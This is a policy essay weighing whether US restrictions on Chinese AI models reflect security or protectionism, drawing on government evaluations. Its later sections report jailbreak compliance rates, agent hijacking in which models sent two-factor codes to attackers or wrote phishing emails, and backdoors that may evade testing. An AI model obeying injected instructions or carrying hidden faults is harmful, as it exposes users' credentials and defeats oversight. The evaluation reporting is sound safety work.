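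Critics reply that none of these concerns applies to a model running on an American company's own computers, and that other governments can also compel their companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order American providers to hand over data stored abroad, and in June 2026 a directive from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, argues that American AI firms now function partly "as instruments of strategic policy". Supporters of restrictions answer that an American company can challenge an order before an independent judge. This difference is real, but it matters less to a government in Jakarta or Brasília, which could reasonably keep its secrets out of hosted models from both the United States and China.

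Location can matter as much as the developer's nationality. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, warned that Chinese laws may also compel cooperation from Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China. Unlike a rule against Chinese developers, a rule about who can read the data, and from where, would cover those employees.

### Behaviour that tests may miss

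Testers can try only a small sample of the requests that a model will receive. A model that passes every test may still behave badly on other requests, either by accident or because someone trained it to. If a fault appears on one request in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Someone who hides a behaviour can also make it appear in circumstances that testers are unlikely to try.

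This argument applies to both hosted and local models. In their joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, Remler cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request touched on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. Testing the model only on ordinary coding requests would not have revealed this.

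Remler allows that some politically slanted behaviour may be an unplanned effect of the training data, so the CrowdStrike result is not evidence of sabotage. Remler's precedent for deliberately planted flaws is Huawei's network equipment, not an AI model. Models without planted flaws also raise a concern. Since 2021, Chinese companies have had to report software vulnerabilities to their government before disclosing them publicly, so Chinese intelligence agencies could learn of a weakness in a model before the Americans who run it do.

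The best reply is that testing has the same limits for a model from California. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) calls for action on Chinese AI, but it also says that "The first problem is not about China, but about AI as a technology", because auditing the software supply chain is so difficult. A company can also limit what a model can do by giving it no passwords or internet access and having people check its work. These precautions are enough for a model that summarizes hotel reviews, but they are much less adequate for one that runs machinery or writes more code than anyone reads.

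Supporters of restrictions have not settled how much testing can achieve. In an August 2026 article in Just Security, Remler listed backdoors (deliberately hidden behaviours) among the risks that are "all measurable". The article proposed a standard that any model could pass, American or foreign, and predicted that "no Chinese model would come close". A test can replace a ban if testers can reliably find backdoors, but otherwise any model that passes could still contain one.

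### Weights that nobody can recall

Supporters also argue that developers can't withdraw published weights and that removing the safeguards is cheap. The House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars in computing. They also report that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

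A company that hosts a model has a chance to spot misuse and stop it, but nobody can do this with a downloaded model. Remler notes that when people linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to plan an influence campaign with ChatGPT, OpenAI could see what they were doing and ban the account. The House committees call attacks in South Korea "an early warning". In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

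The danger is real, but it is a poor argument for banning Americans from using Chinese models. The banks' choice of AI had nothing to do with the attack the committees described, and criminals would not obey a ban. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that published weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce. Companies with something to lose would be the most likely to obey it, including those that use cheap models to find and fix their own security flaws.

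A government that takes this argument seriously would try to influence what developers publish, for example by limiting their access to advanced chips or stopping them from training on American models' answers. Remler reaches a similar conclusion in the think tank's own version of the August article, CNAS (2026), which recommends that the United States "go on offense against China's AI developers". But American open-weight models cannot be recalled either, so a rule on what developers may publish would have to cover them too.

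### Dependence on a rival's model

A country that relies on a rival's technology may lose access in a crisis or have to make concessions to keep it. The House committees argue that China is seeking this kind of leverage. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Use of Chinese models has grown quickly, from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to War on the Rocks. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

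Some terms have since become less generous. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

A government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Beijing decides, because they cannot be recalled. That is a danger when criminals have the model, but here it protects the customer. According to a later article in Lawfare, countries such as Malaysia choose Chinese open-weight models partly because they are "something you can control", though this advantage may not last.

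Remler answers that switching is harder than it looks. A start-up can change models with modest effort, but a ministry cannot once it has adapted a model to national data, trained its staff on it and written procurement rules around it. This is true even if the ministry keeps its copy of the model. It would also have to do without new versions, which matters when models are improving so quickly. The argument is therefore strongest for hosted models and weaker, though still reasonable, for large institutions that run their own. It is hardest to answer for an army, which would most need its supplier during a conflict with the supplier's government.

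Supporters also worry that foreign models could influence what people believe. A locally run copy of DeepSeek's model still tends to repeat Chinese government positions, and Remler cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about Estonia. This is a good reason not to use such a model to write school lessons or brief ministers, but it matters little for sorting invoices. Other countries can make the same complaint about American models. Remler reports that in 2023 Chinese military commentators warned that Western systems could subtly influence users because their training data reflected Western political values.

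### Closed markets and reciprocal treatment

Some supporters argue that a country that shuts out foreign models has no fair claim to sell its own abroad. China's registration rules keep most foreign AI services out and entitle officials to see a model's training data and parameters. That condition would be hard for a company such as OpenAI to accept, because its parameters are its main trade secret. Complaints about unequal access also led to the 1982 moratorium on Mexican and Canadian trucking permits.

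The reciprocity argument mainly concerns hosted services, since Chinese companies may run foreign open-weight models internally. Its one advantage over the security arguments is that China could satisfy it by opening its own market. But it is unrelated to safety, because a reciprocal ban would exclude a harmless Chinese model and admit a dangerous one from a country with an open market. A government that wants reciprocity should say so, because citing safety instead would make the ban a disguised restriction on trade. Beijing is also not solely responsible for the imbalance, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose to stay out of China.

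### Why supporters treat origin as evidence

Supporters of origin-based rules argue that test results are only part of the evidence, so it can be fair to treat two models with the same results differently. They point to ties between Chinese developers and the state. For example, an Australian security company identified a Zhipu researcher as the operator of thousands of social media accounts aimed at Americans. According to Defense One, US agencies also believe that Beijing probably knew that Chinese companies were copying American models.

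The reasoning works like the ban on British cattle during the mad cow epidemic. If inspectors can't reliably detect the disease in a single animal, it makes sense to ask where the animal came from. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a supplier in a rival state has planted a hidden fault in a model, and a 0.1% chance for a domestic supplier. Suppose also that sound models always pass the tests. If *p* is the chance of a fault before testing and *c* is the share of faults that the tests catch, the chance that a model which passed still has a fault is

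*p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*).

| | Before testing | Passed tests that catch 50% of faults | Passed tests that catch 99% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier in a rival state | 5% | 2.6% | 0.05% |
| Domestic supplier | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

After both models pass weak tests, the rival's model is still about 50 times as likely as the domestic one to have a hidden fault. An official could restrict the rival's model for this reason without trying to protect anyone's sales. If the rival's model passes much better tests, it is about as safe as a domestic model that has passed weak ones, and the case for an origin-based rule is weaker.

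The starting percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. The two sides disagree largely about these numbers, and some supporters of restrictions inflate them. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, says China announced in 2017 that it would compel its citizens and companies "to steal secrets from the rest of the world". Article 7 of the law creates a duty to cooperate with intelligence agencies, which is troubling but is not an order to steal.

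When supporters of an origin-based rule also want better tests, that is a sign of good faith, because better tests could make the rule unnecessary. Remler's *Red Lines* asks Congress for $10 million to $20 million a year so that government testers can evaluate Chinese models, and proposes publishing an assessment within 72 hours of each major release.

### Acting before anyone has measured the harm

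The House committees cite Huawei and ZTE to argue for acting quickly. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Years later Congress had to pay for its removal. The committees say something similar happened with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The chairmen wrote that the warning came early and the response "far too late."

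A restriction can be worthwhile even when the harm is uncertain, if removing foreign models becomes more expensive as adoption spreads. Companies can switch models more cheaply before they have built one into their products. Developers also rename and modify open-weight models, so a government that waits may be unable to find them all.

The dispute over Mexican trucks shows a risk of restricting early. In 1995 the United States refused the trucks entry because of unresolved safety concerns, and the refusal kept Mexican carriers from building the long-haul record that might have resolved those concerns. An early restriction on AI need not have this effect, because government testers can download a Chinese model and study it without letting anyone else use it. A government that restricts AI first therefore has less excuse for not later collecting the evidence that could justify lifting the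 restriction.

### Sensitive uses or a general ban

Many supporters ask for limited rules. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025 by Representative John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, aimed to keep "tools built to serve authoritarian interests" out of federal systems, according to *Lawmakers Aim to Wall Off Chinese AI from U.S. Government Agencies* (Lovelace, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton's July 2026 letter asked for broader restrictions on government contractors, as IANS reported in *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic sponsor of Moolenaar's bill, also said of the most powerful future AI that, whether it is American or Chinese, "it should not be released until we know it's safe" (The Washington Times, 2025).

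The compulsion argument supports keeping confidential data out of hosted Chinese services. It could also justify a wider rule for popular apps, because personal data on millions of people is useful to an intelligence agency even if no single user is important. Hidden behaviour and dependence are good reasons to keep a rival's models, including those run locally, out of weapons, power grids and central government systems. These arguments give a restaurant little reason to avoid using a Chinese open-weight model to answer questions about its opening hours.

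Remler's best argument for going further is that no stable line separates sensitive uses from ordinary ones, since code that a start-up writes with a Chinese model may later reach a defence contractor. But the contractor can inspect the code, which is far easier to check than a model's parameters, and should do so whoever or whatever wrote it.

Some people also lean towards a general ban because models are hard to trace, and an agency can't enforce a narrow rule if its suppliers don't know which models they use. A general ban would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the government would have to check millions of private computers instead of a few thousand contractors.

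## The case that the restrictions protect domestic firms

The critics' strongest claim is that the restrictions burden Chinese models more than the stated aims require, and that a few American companies gain from the extra burden. This would be regulatory protectionism by Sykes's definition, whatever the officials intended, so critics do not need to prove that anyone is lying about safety. The trade scholar Aaronson also argues that some governments discriminate against foreign AI firms "with or without direct intent". Many scholars call such policies "AI sovereignty", but Aaronson prefers "AI nationalism" because the policies are oriented towards the nation.

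Aaronson lists several reasons why officials might distort trade. They may face pressure from business leaders to limit foreign competitors, or they may want to make another government change its behaviour. They may also believe that only domestic suppliers can guarantee local control, or that national security requires holding another country back. An official can have all these reasons at once, so a sincere worry about security does not rule out a wish to help local firms. Aaronson's examples concern data, subsidies and chips, but the same motives could lie behind a ban on models.

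### The critics and their interests

The critics with the most immediate stake are small companies that build products on cheap models. In July 2026 nearly 200 companies organized as the Little Tech Association, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked President Trump not to impose a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). In their letter, they asked for better American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide" (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*).

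Larger companies joined in within days. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and others argued in an open letter that Microsoft (2026) posted that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying "frontier-model prices".

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted the companies' talk of democracy and American leadership and pointed to their business interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, a coding platform that signed the letter, uses other developers' models and pays less when those developers compete. OpenAI sells closed models, but it may fear letting the government decide which models a company can offer.

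Chinese state media make the same argument. In the Communist Party's Global Times, Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026) cites a Chinese trade researcher who warned that "inward-looking, protectionist measures" would distort the American market. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) makes a similar argument. China's Foreign Ministry says the country supports open source to make AI more accessible. But China also wants to sell AI abroad and shape the rules for it, and its own registration system keeps out most foreign services. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) calls China's approach "similarly competitive" to the American one. The Chinese critics may be right about American policy, but they add little evidence to what American critics already offer.

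### Pressure rose when a close rival appeared

Within days of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the model had revived plans for restrictions that officials had shelved the year before. China's intelligence law had not changed in the meantime, but American companies now had a Chinese alternative to some of the best domestic models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

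The timing also fits a sincere concern, since a more capable model can do more damage. Axios mentions two other causes, new fears about cyberattacks and the departure of officials who had blocked the earlier plans. Competition from K3 cannot explain those plans, which came a year before it, although Chinese models were already winning customers in 2025.

A regulator concerned only with safety would have set a capability threshold for restrictions in advance and applied it to every developer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, judged K3 to be about as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026, so American companies had been selling models with similar coding ability for months. Any new danger came from K3's published weights, and a threshold for models with published weights would also apply to American developers.

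### American open models face no equal test

In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which AI developers give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. The framework applies only to closed models, according to *AI Confusion*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a policy consultant saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

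The framework tests neither Chinese nor American open-weight models, while procurement rules single out the Chinese ones. A civilian agency may not use DeepSeek's model however well it does in tests, but it may use an American open-weight model that has had no equivalent check. A safety regulator would have tested open-weight models from every country and let agencies use the ones that passed. The Just Security article that called for regulation instead of a ban proposes a similar approach for the whole market.

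The framework burdens OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese rivals, which weakens this argument. CEPA complains that American labs face extra regulation while competing with cheaper models, and in June the government cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. A government that wanted only to protect its leading firms would probably do neither. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration also defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models.

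### Locally run models and the missing exit condition

The DHS order covers American products built on DeepSeek's weights, and section 1651 would cover models derived from Chinese ones. These provisions are hard to justify by the risk to users' data, since a locally run copy sends no data to China. Samm Sacks, a China technology expert quoted in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server.

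Supporters can reasonably argue that the restrictions should cover derivatives because a hidden fault might survive further training. But an official worried about faults would want to know how the finished product behaves and what it has access to. A tool that sorts a park agency's photographs needs less scrutiny than one that writes code for the tax authority. The official could ask the vendor for test results on the finished product and reject it if the results were poor.

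Like the 1995 refusal to admit Mexican trucks, most of the security measures have no set condition for ending them. Such a condition is harder to write when the danger is a foreign government's power over a company. Officials could still promise to lift the ban on locally run models once testers can reliably find faults that other experts have deliberately hidden in models. They could also let each restriction lapse after two years unless they renew it with new evidence. An official who sincerely fears backdoors would lose little by agreeing to either commitment.

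### Who has asked for restrictions

If the restrictions follow Yandle's pattern, some companies that would profit from them will be lobbying for them. Most of the evidence that American labs are doing so comes from anonymous sources. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies propose a way to ban open-source models every three to five months. The source did not name the labs.

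In March 2025, OpenAI came closest to a public request for restrictions. In its submission to the White House's consultation on an AI action plan, it proposed that America's closest partners ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. It later said it was not asking for restrictions on people who use models like DeepSeek.

By July 2026 both leading labs had publicly opposed a ban. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban protectionist and ineffective, according to Forlini. Amodei instead asked for limits on chip exports to China, steps to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers, and stronger safety tests for all models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source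 AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies in general want Washington to regulate training on their models' answers.

All these measures would help Anthropic against its Chinese rivals, but not all of them are protectionist. Stronger tests would burden Anthropic too. A rule against copying would not discriminate by country if it also punished an American company that copied a competitor. Nor would it need to restrict published weights, because the government accuses Moonshot of evading limits on access to Anthropic's model and using export-controlled chips. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026), an article on a law and economics blog, argues that the companies whose models are being copied are best placed to stop it, since they can see suspicious accounts and payments long before a regulator can.

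The clearest written link between a ban and domestic sales is in a senator's letter. Writing to the commerce secretary on July 29, Cotton (2026) warned of backdoors and insecure code and asked for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He wrote that the ban would also send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". A safety regulator would have been just as satisfied if contractors had switched to a safe Japanese model or written the code by hand. As with the truckers, whose "real concern" an appeals judge took to be competition, the commercial aim does not make the safety claim false, and Cotton may well believe in both aims.

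### Warnings in place of a ban

A government can also deter people from using foreign models without making any rule. In a post on July 17, 2026, within a day or so of K3's release, Ball guessed that the Trump administration would come to see that its "best strategy" was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Agencies would issue soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. Ball imagined a Federal Reserve bulletin finding that Chinese models may contain backdoors, and added, "It needn't be that well justified." Banks and other regulated companies would then avoid the models. In Ball's view, the warnings should not frighten the big cloud companies, because startups would then go to "sketchier providers".

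The reaction was hostile. onusoz (2026) reposted the text with a sarcastic remark about "crony capitalist cartels", and the entrepreneur Will Manidis read it as a call to "clear the American market of a cheaper frontier competitor". If agencies did drive customers away like this, domestic firms would gain protection that nobody had voted for. An importer can pay a tariff's published rate and still get the goods, but a bank that reads that its model may contain a backdoor has no rate to pay and no ruling to appeal. Stout similarly argues that trade law requires evidence of low prices and of injury when American firms complain that a foreign rival is selling below cost, whereas an agency can issue a warning without proving either.

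Ball said the post was a prediction, not a recommendation. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, reprints the post in full and agrees, adding that Ball opposes an outright ban on Chinese models. Ball had also written that federal departments blocked Chinese AI by "citing ill-justified claims of danger", which suggests he does not want more such claims. CEPA nevertheless says that Ball "has advocated" guidance of this kind. The post's wording allows both readings, since it opens with "I would guess" and closes with "I'd assume they will do some version of this", but in between explains how to issue such guidance well. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* points out that Ball's employer faces price pressure from Moonshot. Whether agencies actually behave this way matters more to the protectionism argument than what Ball intended.

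The evidence for Ball's description is mixed. DHS issued its order a week after his post and said that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware", wording close to that of the imaginary bulletin. But DHS did not publish the order until October, so it could not have worked as a public warning before then. The joint warning in September fits Ball's description less well because it named six companies and specifically accused them of copying. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, replied to Ball that Congress had restricted DeepSeek through "the democratic process". That is a fair answer about the Pentagon's ban, but it doesn't cover the warnings, which were issued without a vote.

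An agency that issued such a warning in good faith would publish the tests behind it, name the versions tested, and withdraw the warning when the developer fixed the fault. Security agencies already do much of this for ordinary software flaws.

### What the restrictions cost users

The Decoder reports average costs per task that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured in July 2026. The last column shows the cost of a million tasks at those averages.

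| Model | Cost per task | Cost of a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 | $940,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $1.04 | $1,040,000 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $1.80 | $1,800,000 |

Early reviewers rated K3 about equal to Opus 4.8. A company that had to switch from K3 to Opus would pay 91% more, but one that switched to Sol would pay 11% more and get a stronger model. CEPA says K3 costs half as much as Sol, but that may be the price per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge, and K3 uses unusually many tokens. An opinion piece in Semafor asked how K3 could threaten American labs if it was neither better nor cheaper.

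The figures for K3 probably understate what startups would lose, because many of them use cheaper Chinese models. One developer whom thezvi quotes found K3 too expensive and preferred models from Zhipu and DeepSeek. Startups can also retrain open-weight models for their own products more freely than closed ones. Suhail Doshi, of the startup Particle, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" after a ban, according to CEPA. Doshi has an obvious interest in saying so, and the effect would depend on each company's costs. If the price of AI doubled, total costs would rise by 10% for a company that spends 10% of its budget on AI, which most firms could survive, and by 70% for one that spends 70%.

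A ban could also raise prices for people who never use Chinese models, as the inspection charge did for parents who bought domestic car seats. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models "apply some price pressure". David Manheim, one of thezvi's sources, doubts this effect is very large, because the price of using a model depends mostly on computing costs, not the developer's markup.

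Many American companies already depend on Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that businesses were moving to them before K3 came out. Cotton's letter cites Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi and whose tools defence contractors use, and an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. The estimate appears to come from a remark by the investor Martin Casado, who was speaking only of startups that use open-source models. If a quarter of all startups use open-source models, about one startup in five would be using Chinese ones. Cotton uses the high figure to show how exposed the country is, but if so many startups did use Chinese models, a ban would also cost more.

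The effects of retaliation are harder to estimate. Semafor reports that Beijing has vowed to respond if the United States imposes its threatened sanctions on Chinese AI firms. OpenAI and Anthropic already stay out of China, so Beijing would probably have to target other American exporters, as Mexico did in the trucking dispute. China might also stop its companies from publishing new model weights, which would hurt the same startups that an American ban would.

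### Protecting an AI industry openly

Some people openly argue that a country should protect its AI industry. They say that the best models are very expensive to train, and that companies will stop investing if free copies of nearly equal quality take their customers. Ball makes part of this case in a post, writing that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips. Cotton adds that if foreign customers build on American models, the United States can set "standards, norms, and dependencies". Europeans make the case for protection from American companies. CEPA reports that after the June order against Anthropic, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, called for Europe to "reserve our data and our market" for its own technology firms.

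Stout rejects the investment argument. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones pose little threat, and if they stop, the best models were not worth the extra money. This is a good reply to a company that has lost sales, but it does not address the strategic argument, because a customer who chooses the cheaper model has little reason to consider what happens to the country if the supplier's government later cuts off access.

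Even people who want protection have good reasons to argue for it openly. Stout wants officials who suspect China of dumping, or selling below cost to ruin competitors, to bring a trade case and prove it. Stout doubts they could, since a laboratory that gives its models away cannot easily raise the price later to recover its losses. That is less certain now that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Officials would at least examine that evidence in a trade case, whereas a vague warning about backdoors would make people less likely to believe a later warning, even if that backdoor were real.

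Open support can also cost less. In the car seat example, a subsidy of $20 for each domestic seat would have given domestic makers the same $10,000 as the inspection charge, with the price still at $100. The treasury would have paid $12,000 for 600 seats, so the country would have lost $2,000, compared with $3,000 under a tariff and $9,000 under the inspection charge. (This leaves out the cost of raising the taxes.)

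For AI, the equivalent would be to pay American developers to publish good open-weight models. Cotton wants the government to support an open AI ecosystem as well as ban Chinese models, and CEPA reports that the commerce secretary is considering ways to encourage American labs to release open models. Unlike a ban, this would give users more choice, but it could be expensive. Ball recalls that when he was in government, supporters of open models lobbied for a federally funded data centre costing eleven or twelve figures (at least $10 billion), so that startups could train models at subsidised rates and give them away.

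## Is foreign AI measurably less safe?

The Chinese models that the US government tested in 2025 were much easier to misuse and to hijack than the leading American ones. By mid-2026 a newer Chinese model had closed part of the gap, although American models still did better on several tests. These results are much stronger evidence that the gap exists than that a developer's country causes it, because testers mostly compared Chinese models that anyone can download with American models that run behind extra filters on their developers' servers.

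### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

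Some of the tests used *jailbreaks*, wordings that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In an earlier experiment, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, and Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked.

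CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an AI agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of the user's, for example after opening an email that contains them. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do this as agents running on American frontier models. For example, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). In another test, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI ran all of these tests in a simulated environment.

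The last set of 190 questions concerned Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

### Newer models

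CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models left out jailbreaks and hijacking. Its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capabilities and censorship, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capabilities and cost.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, tested the model's resistance to hijacking. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

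GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

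The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI ran the newest government test of a leading Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. The institutes called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

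| What the test measures | Who is mainly at risk | DeepSeek models, 2025 | Later Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | The user | 12 times as likely to obey the attacker as American frontier models | GLM-5.2 resisted all public attacks, but tailored ones less well than closed American models |
| Harmful requests | Other people | 94% compliance after a jailbreak, against 8% | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but answered more biology questions than American models |
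| Security of generated code | The user | Up to 50% more likely to contain severe flaws on topics sensitive in China (CrowdStrike) | Not in CAISI's tests |
| Political censorship | Readers | Four times as many party narratives | Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| Hacking ability | The public | Below the best American models | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also below them |

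### Whose safety is at stake

Hijacking matters most to the people who use a model. A small firm that lets an agent read its invoices could lose its passwords through no fault of its own, whatever country the attacker comes from. The 2025 results were therefore a good reason not to run agents on DeepSeek's models. The reason is weaker for GLM-5.2, but no model is immune. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once.

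Security flaws in generated code also harm users, but they have received less attention. CAISI's software benchmarks test whether code works, and working code can still be insecure. CrowdStrike compared R1's behaviour on sensitive and ordinary topics, so its finding does not show how R1's code compares with an American model's.

A model that complies with harmful requests mainly endangers third parties. For open-weight models, refusal tests are a poor measure of the risk from criminals, who can remove the refusals. A high refusal rate still helps against people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

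Refusals can also leave users less safe. After a breach in 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack commands it needed to submit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A benchmark that gives a point for every refusal would have scored the American models higher for refusing.

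Raw hacking ability mostly concerns governments and network defenders, and on this measure Chinese models appear less dangerous. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In 2025 the American open-weight model gpt-oss beat all three DeepSeek models on both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's testers met few refusals, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro declined a task, they usually just asked again.

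### Political refusals and a Chinese yardstick

Censorship serves the Chinese state, but it can also mislead a reader who wants to know what happened in Beijing in 1989. It varies a good deal by language. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as the most censored DeepSeek model, but it was much less censored in English and hardly at all in Spanish and Arabic.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the political element by giving ten models requests that differed only in the place named. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse if the request concerned China than if it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They refused especially often when asked to help organize people, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. The pattern also appeared in open-weight models.

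*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) concluded instead that a model which often complies with requests about one country does so for others too. It tested older and mostly smaller models, and it compared material from different countries. Liu and colleagues changed only the setting, which makes their design better at detecting special treatment of China. But they do not claim to know the cause, because Chinese models differ from others in training data and design as well as in the rules their developers face.

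American models look less safe on at least one test by Chinese researchers. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in schools. The three American models declined 39.5% to 50.4% of the requests that the researchers thought a model should refuse. Three of the four general-purpose Chinese models declined 94.7% to 99.0%, and the fourth declined 61.1%.

Much of the gap came from content that is sensitive under Chinese norms. The gap between the two groups was 28.9 percentage points larger on this content than on material that is harmful anywhere, such as instructions for violence. Chinese models also refused more of the universally harmful requests. Differences in the questions help explain why this result differs from CAISI's. A model that refuses almost every plain request can still comply with a jailbreak, and only 100 of the 1,000 items in the safety test were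 jailbreaks, while CAISI's most striking figure depended on one.

A Chinese official could cite this study to keep American models out of schools, much as an American official could cite CAISI's. But Jiang and colleagues say that refusing region-specific content measures conformity with one jurisdiction's rules, and that whether it is desirable depends on where a school uses the model. Across the nine models they tested, those with higher safety scores tended to have lower practical teaching scores, with a correlation of −0.83, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

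### What developers disclose

Buyers can also compare what developers publish about their safety work. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported GLM-5.2's coding results but nothing on its safeguards, its resistance to hijacking or its hacking ability. American developers of closed models have been more open about some dangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers of leading closed models recently rated these models as "High" risk for cyber and biological misuse and added safeguards.

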